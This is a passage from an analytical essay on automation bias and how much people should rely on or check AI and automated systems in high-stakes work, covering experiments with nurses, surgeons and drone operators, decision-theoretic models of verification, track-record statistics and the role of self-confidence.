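A nurse on a night shift might use a dashboard that rates each patient's risk. The nurse cannot watch everyone, and while one patient needs an injection immediately, the dashboard seems to be monitoring the others. During the first week, the nurse checks most of the "low risk" ratings against the patients' charts and finds them correct. After that, every check seems to take time away from someone who needs it more, so the nurse makes fewer of them. Nothing seems to go wrong, partly because the system is usually right and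 partly because nobody notices the mistakes in ratings that go unchecked. One night the dashboard rates a patient as low risk although their heart rate has been climbing for hours, and the nurse, who no longer checks the ratings, misses it.

If people check a system less after it improves, they can lose much of the benefit. Suppose a system gets 5% of its ratings wrong, and a nurse checks 80% of the ratings and catches every error among them. Out of 1,000 ratings, 50 are wrong and 10 errors get through. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1% but the nurse checks only 10% of the ratings, 10 are wrong and 9 errors get through.

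The account also explains why high stakes might not keep people from deferring too much. In safety-critical work, the tasks that compete for attention are often dangerous too. A nurse who opens one more chart leaves another patient waiting, so caring more about patients' lives does not help the nurse decide where to look. High stakes would help more if people knew which output was likely to be wrong, but they can't tell that from a long run of correct outputs.

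In more recent research, Romeo and Conti note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it depends more on mental load than on multitasking itself. The harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it when they should not. Some of the bias also arises because people tend to save mental effort and look for information that confirms what they already believe. Other influences include professional expertise and knowledge of AI. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to make decisions more accurate, but that getting people to put more effort into verification reduces complacency.

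The newer view fits the experiments better than the classic one. The nurses assessed patients in a short exercise, without having to run a ward at the same time. The drone operators had not seen a long run of correct outputs that could have made them complacent, and half the volunteers in the main fire experiment had just watched the robot fail. None of these experiments reproduced the slow decline in checking that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. They seem to show that people who are paying attention to a problem often cannot tell whether they or the machine is right, and tend to defer to the machine. A driver who has stopped watching the road might respond to a reminder of the danger, but it is less clear what a reminder would do for a nurse who has read the chart and believes the red bar.

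### Students in simulated danger

Critics can point out that almost none of these people were practising experts. The nursing participants were mostly undergraduates, and only 12 of the 462 were licensed. The drone operators were students and online volunteers doing a memory task that, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, bears no resemblance to real military target identification. Experienced professionals have more knowledge they can use to contradict a machine. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews found less over-reliance among experienced users, though it did not disappear.

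Mistakes in these studies couldn't hurt anyone, either, because the students' missiles were simulated and the nurses' cases were historical. People might be much more careful with a real patient. Nurses can also examine a real patient and revise their judgment, whereas the ratings they entered on a screen were final.

Defenders of the view have a fairly good answer to the objection that expertise protects people from deferring too much. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and reported that simple practice does not cure it. The surgeons who judged the gallbladder overlays accepted most of the incorrect ones. Morey and colleagues, who adjusted for clinical experience in their analysis, write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. There is also separate evidence of automation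 bias among doctors.

People who hold this view have a weaker answer to the objection that the danger was not real. Wagner's slides describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. Fifteen of them said afterwards that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those let it in anyway. This avoids the problem of pretend danger, but the students were doing the robot a favour rather than taking its advice, and presumably most thought a bomb very unlikely.

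Some soldiers' comments suggest otherwise. In the field study *Robots in the Moral Loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human, and many of those advised by the robot doubted that it understood morality. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." None mentioned following it blindly. People may defer less when they think a question is about right and wrong than when they are trying to remember a symbol, which would fit Bigman and Gray's results. But hardly anyone would describe their own behaviour as blind obedience, so what participants did in Holbrook's experiments is better evidence of reliance than these written comments.

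More fundamentally, none of the nursing, drone and fire experiments compared high stakes with low ones. The drone task, for example, had no version in which the symbols marked warehouses and shops, so nobody can tell whether the thought of dead children made people more deferential, less so or neither. The experiments support the claim that people often defer to bad advice despite high stakes, but not the stronger claim that stakes make no difference.

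### The strike on a school in Minab

A real case involving professionals and deaths would avoid both objections, and some people think one occurred in 2026. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

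At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Checking may have been hurried, since a thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. But this average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance. Outdated intelligence could also have misled an analyst working without AI. To call the strike over-reliance, we would need to know what the system recommended, what other evidence the officers had and whether they looked at it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

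## The view that extra caution is reasonable when much is at stake

Experimenters usually know which answers were right, so they can count every rejection of a good answer as a mistake. The person who rejected it did not know. People who hold the third view think that much of what looks like a prejudice against machines is ordinary prudence, because a sensible person takes more care when an error could kill someone. Their argument has four premises:

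1. A person in charge of a dangerous task should minimise the expected harm, which is the probability of each error multiplied by how bad it would be.
2. The more harm an error would do, the more time and effort it is worth spending on checks that prevent it.
3. A system with a good track record may still fail too often for a task in which failures kill.
4. The person sometimes knows something about the case that the system does not.

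If these claims are true, people should check a system's output more often as the stakes rise, but that does not mean they should choose a worse adviser.

### Choosing between two advisers

Suppose a person must choose between two advisers, one wrong 30% of the time and the other 40%, and any error causes a loss of L. The expected losses are 0.3L and 0.4L, so choosing the worse adviser adds 0.1L to the expected loss. This is 1 if L is 10, and 100,000 if L is a million. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for the better adviser. The German students who picked human experts for serious tasks, knowing that the algorithm succeeded more often, can't defend their choice as caution if they believed the success rates and thought all failures equally bad.

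They could defend choosing the human if they expected the algorithm's failures to be worse. With these error rates, the human is the better choice if the algorithm's average failure does over a third more damage than the human's (0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33). *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman, gives a general method for comparing humans and machines at detecting failures. The method accounts for how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how good or bad each outcome is.

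Suppose 10 out of 1,000 scans show a tumour. An AI misses 2 of the tumours and raises 20 false alarms, while a doctor misses 1 and raises 50. The AI is more accurate overall, with 22 errors to the doctor's 51. But the doctor finds one more tumour and raises 30 more false alarms, so anyone who thinks a missed tumour is over 30 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the doctor. A patient who hears only that the AI is "98% accurate" has good reason to hesitate, because that figure doesn't separate missed tumours from false alarms.

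### Deciding whether to check

In practice, people can often check a system's answer before acting on it. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that a check corrects, and b the share of its correct answers that a check spoils, as when a doctor talks themselves out of a correct diagnosis. A check costs c, in the same units as L. Without a check, the expected loss is eL. With one, it is

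$$c + L\,[\,e(1-d) + (1-e)\,b\,]$$

Checking is worthwhile when this is less than eL, which simplifies to

$$L\,[\,e\,d - (1-e)\,b\,] > c$$

Suppose a check corrects half of the system's errors (d = 0.5), spoils 1 in 200 of its correct answers (b = 0.005) and takes 1 unit of effort. A system with a 2% error rate gets 200 of every 10,000 answers wrong. Checking all 10,000 corrects 100 errors and spoils 49 correct answers, so 10,000 units of effort reduce the number of errors by 51. Checking is therefore worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth more than about 196 units of effort.

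If the error rate is 0.5%, there are only 50 errors. Checking corrects 25 of them but spoils about 50 correct answers, so the total rises by about 25. Higher stakes make this worse because each added error does more harm. With these values of d and b, checking can help only if the system's error rate is above about 1%.

This supports the second premise, but higher stakes can justify more checking only if the checks remove more errors than they add. They cannot justify choosing a worse adviser. The 0.5% result assumes that the errors a check corrects and those it introduces are equally harmful. If the corrected errors are more than twice as bad, checking can be worthwhile even in that case.

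A bad check can also do harm in groups of AI systems. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can overrule them. In one version, the workers become unreliable together in 10% of cases, and the verifier is always wrong in exactly those cases. Checking every answer gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without checks. Checking only the closest votes, about 8% of cases, lowers the error rate to 10.39%. A nurse who rechecks only the ratings that seem doubtful follows the same strategy, though it depends on those ratings being the most likely to be wrong.

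Even when much is at stake, extra checking is worthwhile only up to a point. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a more thorough check is worth its extra cost only if that cost is less than the loss from an error (L) multiplied by the probability that an error is present and by the increase in the share of errors found. If the system has a 2% error rate and a second check raises the share of errors found from 50% to 60%, the second check is worth 0.002L, a fifth of what the first was worth (ignoring correct answers that checking spoils).

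### Being wrong about the error rate

People rarely know a system's exact error rate, and a mistake in one direction can be much worse than the same mistake in the other. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft. If there is an error, it takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. In this example, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

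Lijo concludes that people who have to be wrong about their AI should be wrong "in the paranoid direction". A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is checks too little and loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is checks too much and loses only about 7 minutes.

The argument for extra caution is a good one when checks are harmless. In Lijo's model they nearly are, because a check never makes a correct answer wrong and excessive checking only takes time. But a worried doctor who keeps looking for problems may eventually mistake something harmless for one and operate unnecessarily.

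Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When the reviewer was told that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs kept a wrong figure, up from none. A false reputation for reliability can therefore let errors through, though people may not respond to one in the same way.

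### How much a track record proves

Most people judge a system's error rate from its past performance. If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about one failure in 333 cases.

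*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in 100 operations could still have a true injury rate of 3%.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the bound means that if the true failure rate were higher, a record this clean would have at most a 5% chance of occurring. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. Calculating that probability also requires specifying how likely various failure rates seemed before testing began.

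When the stakes are higher, people need more evidence before they stop checking. In Lijo's example, the worker needs 352 checked drafts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. If a missed error wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold for stopping would fall to about 0.083%, and the worker would need about 3,600 error-free drafts. So two people can reasonably treat the same system differently after 1,000 successes if one uses it for memos and the other for drug doses.

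However, it would be a mistake to treat the upper bound as the best estimate. Suppose a surgeon fails in 0.2% of cases, and a machine has had no failures in 1,000. The machine's upper bound of 0.3% makes the surgeon look safer. But someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely should now expect the machine to fail in about 0.1% of cases, half the surgeon's rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can lead to poor decisions, and says it is better to be "candid than conservative", using all the available information rather than a deliberately pessimistic figure.

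The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. Successes can cluster in the same way, so a thousand trips along one dry motorway are in some respects closer to one test than to a thousand.

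Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how confident a very sceptical assessor should be as the number of cases without a failure grows. If the assessor doubts that the cases are independent, confidence first rises and eventually falls, because a very long run without failures starts to look like evidence that conditions have been unusually easy. Even a large number of cases without a failure, such as the many miles driven by a robotaxi fleet, therefore cannot remove every doubt about conditions the system has not met. This is a worst-case calculation, so it does not mean that most people should trust a system less the longer it works.

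An AI's past cases can also be easier than the ones in which people most want help. If an AI gets 0.1% of routine scans wrong and 10% of difficult ones, and 95% of its past cases were routine, its overall error rate is about 0.6%. A doctor who consults it only about difficult scans would face an error rate of 10%, about 17 times the overall rate.

A record can show no failures because nobody looked hard enough for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm, in how many patients and for how long. This is especially important when people have stopped checking, because errors that nobody notices are recorded as successes. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with safety monitors that intervene. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that it needed to brake. They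 also find that a record that combines misses and false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret it cautiously.

The third premise is therefore well supported. But a good record is still evidence, and human records have the same problems. A surgeon's successes can come from easy cases, and a surgeon who has done 100 operations has a much shorter record than most software.

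### Knowing something the system does not

A doctor might know that a patient has just stopped taking a drug, or a controller might hear panic in a pilot's voice. If the system lacks this information, overruling it can be right even if it performs better than the person on average. But people can easily overestimate how much their extra knowledge improves the decision.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this mathematically. They separate what the AI adds to a person's knowledge from the harm the person does by badly combining the AI's information with their own. Their main example is counting the same evidence twice. A doctor worried by a blood test sees that the AI has also flagged the patient and becomes almost certain the patient is ill, although the AI flagged the patient because of the same test.

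In their model, the best arrangement depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, even a person who double-counts the shared information does better with the AI's advice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it until the AI improves. With a large overlap, advice never helps enough to be worthwhile, and the best choice moves directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI gets better. If people never learn to combine the information properly, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice in all three cases.

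The same mistake can occur when a person overrules a system. For example, a radiologist might object to an AI's rating of a lung nodule as benign because the nodule has irregular edges and the patient is a heavy smoker. If the AI was given only the scan, the smoking history is new information, but the rating already takes the edges into account, perhaps badly. A radiologist who treats both as reasons the AI missed is counting the edges twice.

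An experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) suggests that people also leave much of an AI's information unused. Participants made yes-or-no judgments, first without an AI's predictions and then with them. The researchers measured how much a perfect reasoner could improve on guessing by using each set of answers. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the largest possible improvement, and people's unaided answers about 15%. The answers people gave after seeing the AI's predictions provided about 30%, less than half of what they would have achieved by copying the AI.

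This is the most serious objection to the fourth premise, because overconfident people also say that they know something the machine does not. One way to check whether they do is to ask them to name the information and explain why the system lacks it. "The patient stopped her medication yesterday" could pass this test. Someone who says only "it doesn't look right to me" would fail it, although an expert's unease can occasionally reflect something real that the expert can't put into words. A hospital could also record the reasons staff give for overruling the AI and later check whether staff who gave those reasons were right more often than the AI.

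### What counts as appropriate reliance

If caution can be reasonable even when the system turns out to be right, researchers need a definition of appropriate reliance that does not depend only on the outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a common definition, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By this standard, a person who accepts every answer from a very accurate system is merely complying rather than relying on it appropriately, however good their results are.

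Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a different standard. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from the one they would have given alone:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{human's answer})$$

The appropriate level of reliance on an AI is that of an ideal reasoner who has the same information as the person and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if they rely on the AI more than this and under-relies if they rely on it less. Following an answer that turns out to be wrong is not a mistake if it had the higher expected payoff given the information available at the time.

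Guo and colleagues then distinguish two reasons people do worse than an ideal reasoner. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. Always following the AI would get 60 right. The ideal reasoner would get 80 right by following the AI on 60 scans and the doctor's own judgment on the other 40. The doctor actually follows the AI on 70 scans and gets 65 right. An ideal reasoner who had to follow the AI on 70 scans would get 75 right. The doctor therefore loses 5 correct answers by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and another 10 by following it on the wrong scans (discrimination loss).

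They used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped. Their performance suffered mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave an answer before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but were no better at telling when the AI was right.

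In the third experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at it that even an ideal reasoner gained almost nothing from the human answers. Under the common definition, a person who accepted all the AI's advice would be failing to tell good advice from bad, but under Guo and colleagues' definition they would be relying on the AI almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues' definition is more useful in safety-critical work, where the aim is to prevent harm.

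In this framework, making every payoff ten times larger does not change which answer is the better bet, so the appropriate level of reliance stays the same. It changes only if one kind of error becomes worse relative to the other. This matches the comparison between 0.3L and 0.4L. But the framework leaves out the time and effort that checking takes, and higher stakes make the clearest difference to whether checking is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that it allows only a choice between two answers, so it does not suit a controller who settles on an estimate between their own and the system's.

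### Following a system against one's own evidence

Some philosophers think calculating payoffs misses part of what is wrong with deference. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when people follow a system without looking at evidence that contradicts it, and compare this to negligence. They call it strong automation bias when people look at the evidence and follow the system anyway, and object to this because those people give up their own judgment.

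Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the second with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts replaced their own answer with a contradictory one from the AI. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the experts could not know in advance which switches would help, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance. By Guo and colleagues' standard, some of the 38 may have been reasonable decisions with bad results.

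Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people who doubt their own answer are being rational when they defer. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income will repay. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with this kind of work, but follows the rating because the AI has usually been right. This does seem to be a mistake, but the calculation leads to the same conclusion, because the officer has a specific reason to think that the AI's usual error rate does not apply to this applicant.

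Their moral argument goes further. When a decision could seriously harm someone, they argue, "it has generally proven reliable in the past" does not sufficiently justify ignoring contrary evidence. People keep a human in charge so that someone will treat the system's advice as open to question and can give the person affected reasons specific to their case. The human may still follow the system, but only after thinking about it.

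The argument for independent judgment is strongest when exercising it improves the decision, or at least does no harm. If a system is wrong 0.5% of the time and human checks add more errors than they remove, a duty to exercise independent judgment harms more patients. Many patients would presumably prefer the lower error rate to a better explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree, since they think deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time.

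### Numbers that people rarely have

A practical objection to this view is that people at work hardly ever know e, d and b. A hospital may know how often its AI was wrong in a trial, but it is much less likely to know how often its own doctors correct the AI's errors or change its correct answers to wrong ones. Without these numbers, a person who checks the AI because the stakes are high can't tell whether doing so is good judgment or a harmful habit.

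People may also be cautious to protect themselves rather than those their decisions affect. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions, though many of them did not consider it particularly reliable. Fear of blame can similarly make a doctor order a needless test.

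Researchers can estimate d and b by mixing known errors into a system's output, and the gallbladder experiment did something close to this. The surgeons rejected 39% of the wrong overlays (d = 0.39) and 23% of the correct ones (b = 0.23). If accepting a wrong overlay is as bad as rejecting a correct one, rejecting overlays at these rates helps only when more than 37% of them are wrong, and only about 31% were.

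But the two kinds of error are unlikely to be equally harmful. A surgeon who rejects a correct overlay may lose a few minutes, while one who follows an incorrect overlay may cut a bile duct. The surgeons wrongly rejected about 37 overlays and rightly rejected about 28, so their caution was worthwhile if following an incorrect overlay is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one (37 ÷ 28). In a real operation it is probably much more harmful than that, so the 19 surgeons' choices could do less harm than accepting every overlay, even though they produced more errors.

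When some errors do more harm than others, it can also be sensible to rely on some of a system's outputs more than others. Elder and colleagues (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, paid people according to how well they bet on basketball games with an AI's advice. The payments encouraged risk-taking, and the advice was most valuable when it told people not to bet, though participants undervalued the advice overall. A surgeon could likewise stop whenever an overlay marks an artery, since stopping does little harm if the overlay is wrong, but check the tissue before cutting where the overlay shows none.

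## The view that self-confidence decides who defers

People at work don't have the numbers to calculate when they should defer to a system, so they go by how sure they feel. The fourth view is that this feeling mostly determines whether they defer, and that people defer to a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If so, a good track record isn't enough to persuade a confident person to defer, because they may agree that the system is usually right and still expect to do better. The stakes would matter only indirectly, by changing how much people trust the system or themselves.

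### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) developed this idea using a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports the four experiments behind it. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could let them run or take over by hand. As faults came and went, the operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. In general, they used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

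In simplified form, the model is

$$A_t = \varphi A_{t-1} + \beta\,(T_t - S_t) + b + \varepsilon_t$$

where A is how much the operator uses automatic control in trial t, T is trust, S is self-confidence, b is the operator's lasting preference for automatic or manual control, and ε is random variation. The term φA represents habit, since operators tend to carry on as they did in the previous trial.

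Suppose an operator rates their trust in the automatic controller at 7 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 5. The gap of +2 favours automatic control. If a fault lowers their trust to 4, the gap becomes −1 and they start to take over. A colleague with the same trust of 7 but a self-confidence of 9 would lean towards manual control. Even if the controller performed perfectly, the colleague's gap could rise to only +1, because trust cannot exceed 10.

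The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. That is a strong fit, but it isn't all due to trust and self-confidence, because the model also includes habit and each operator's lasting preference. Someone who always runs a pump by hand is easy to predict without knowing their trust or self-confidence. Cause and effect may also run both ways, because operators who take over get more practice, which may make them more confident.

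Lee found the same pattern in another experiment with different faults. He also found that trust recovers slowly, with the effects of a fault lasting several trials, and that operators looked more often at controllers they distrusted.

### Chess moves, aircraft and share prices

Later researchers tested the idea with AI advice. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned how good the final move was and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Partway through, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for the others.

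*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) summarizes a chess experiment in which self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's suggestions. It also quotes the finding that people "often misattribute blame to themselves" and keep relying on a bad AI. Someone who switches to the AI's move and loses a piece may conclude that they are poor at chess. As their self-confidence falls, the gap between it and their trust in the AI widens, and they become more likely to take the next bad suggestion. Participants received feedback only on their final move, so those who had given up a good move for a bad one could not easily find out.

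In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people blamed the model. This may be because they saw the model's forecasts scored separately, while the chess players had chosen the final move themselves. A surgeon who follows a wrong overlay has also made the final choice, as the chess players did.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

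Participants first completed five practice rounds and learned which answers were right. When an AI later advised them, those who had got none of the five right switched their answers over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right. Both figures include cases in which the AI agreed and there was no reason to switch. People with a perfect practice score followed an AI still in testing only 16% of the time, compared with about 20% for a tested one. But people followed a well-trained human analyst about 24% of the time whatever their practice score, which the view does not predict.

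Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, although they never asked people how confident they were. This would be a serious problem if high scorers were better at the task, and so right to ignore the advice. But the average score was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most of the differences between people were probably luck. If so, the result is modest evidence that merely feeling competent makes people defer less.

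In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 participants read short summaries of company earnings calls. They used a slider to predict whether each share price would rise or fall and to report how sure they were. They then saw a prediction from an AI with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%. The table shows how often they adopted the AI's prediction when it contradicted their own.

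| | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| More confident first answers | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Less confident first answers | 39.8% | 44.9% |

People who felt sure of their answer switched to the answer of an AI with a good record less often than people who felt unsure switched to that of an AI barely better than a coin toss. This is the clearest evidence that a good record isn't enough to make people defer. A good record did nearly double how often people switched when they felt sure. The increase was smaller when they felt unsure, and could be chance. People seem to want a stronger reason to change an answer they feel sure of.

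### Asking a language model

Two recent experiments imitate the way people use chatbots. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and let them request advice that GPT-4 had written in advance. People asked for it 81% of the time. Those who were more confident in their own planning asked less often and copied less of the advice, while confidence in the AI had the opposite effect. In the statistical model of who asked, the two effects were nearly equal in size (−1.68 and +1.64), as one would expect if people subtract their confidence in themselves from their confidence in the AI.

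Self-confidence did not help people notice that the researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. About 30% of the plans that people wrote without advice included the step, compared with 15% of those written with advice. A confident person may be less likely to ask an AI for help and yet be no better at checking its advice.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. For each of 30 questions, people either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer. The odds that a person would delegate were about 21% higher if their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower if their self-confidence was 10 points higher.

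Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter more than self-confidence. Their estimates (1.92 and −1.54, each with a standard error of about 0.3) are too imprecise to be sure of that, but they are evidence against the idea that self-confidence alone decides who defers. They fit Lee and Moray's version of the idea, in which both matter, quite well.

The experiment also shows why a good record can raise people's opinion of an AI only slowly. After each answer, participants changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory requires. They also carried impressions from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy was completely different.

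### Justified and unjustified confidence

This doesn't show that confident people are wrong to overrule an AI. Suppose two people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Both feel equally sure, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the results are as follows.

| | Person who is right 90% of the time | Person who is right 60% of the time |
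|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 26 | 44 |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 18 | 12 |
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 8 | 32 |
| Correct answers if they always overrule the AI | 90 | 60 |
| Correct answers if they always follow it | 80 | 80 |

The two feel equally sure, so they are likely to treat the AI the same way. If both overrule it every time, the better one gains 10 correct answers and the worse one loses 20. A campaign to make staff less confident would therefore improve the worse one's accuracy but reduce the better one's.

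The more accurate person could still benefit from knowing which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose they get 78 of 80 easy questions right but only 12 of 20 hard ones. If the AI is also right on 80% of the hard questions, following it on those would raise their score there from 12 to 16 and their total from 90 to 94.

People can feel equally confident and still differ widely in accuracy. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of texts and judged which one a human had written. Some were told after each answer whether they were right. Average confidence was about the same with feedback as without (4.2 and 4.3 out of 7). But people who felt very sure were usually right if they had feedback, whereas those who felt surest without it made the most mistakes and did worse than chance.

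In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 participants logical reasoning problems and found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI. A tutorial intended to give people a more accurate view of their ability helped those who had overestimated themselves, but it may have made reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves. Many drivers also rate themselves above average, so the problem probably extends beyond logic puzzles.

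### Correcting people's confidence

If misplaced self-confidence makes people rely on AI poorly, correcting that confidence should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?*, with three studies in which people used details such as age and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first, with 94 participants, people whose stated confidence was further from their actual accuracy relied on the AI less appropriately. The gap correlated with both under-reliance (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted any wrong final answer as either under-reliance or over-reliance, so someone who is bad at guessing incomes would tend to score badly on all of these measures.

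The second study compared ways of correcting people's confidence, without an AI. Two worked. One made people explain why their answer might be wrong, which they found tiring. The other gave them 20 practice cases and showed them how their confidence compared with their results. People who received no help had the least accurate confidence, but they rated its accuracy higher than either of these groups rated theirs. Asking staff whether they are overconfident is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

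In the third study, 57 people received this practice and 60 did not, and both groups worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The practice reduced under-reliance and improved final accuracy, but made no clear difference to over-reliance. When people disagreed with the AI, those who had practised were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, and made matters worse when it was not.

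Better-placed confidence may account for little of the improvement. After practice, people were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion, and seeing it did not significantly improve their accuracy. When they first disagreed with the AI, they were no more likely than the other group to end up with the right answer. The simplest explanation is that 20 practice cases made people better at guessing incomes. A similar improvement in skill would be useful in a hospital, but it would be the result of ordinary training.

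Takayanagi and colleagues make the bolder claim that shaping self-confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. They compared confident answers with unconfident ones but did not try to change anyone's confidence. People accepted correct AI predictions 27.9% of the time when confident and 41.2% when unconfident, a relative increase of 48%. But they also accepted more wrong predictions when unconfident, 43.2% compared with 20.9% when confident. Getting the benefit without the harm would require lowering people's confidence when the AI was right and raising it when the AI was wrong. Anyone who could tell those cases apart could correct the AI directly, without changing people's confidence.

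### Experience and familiarity

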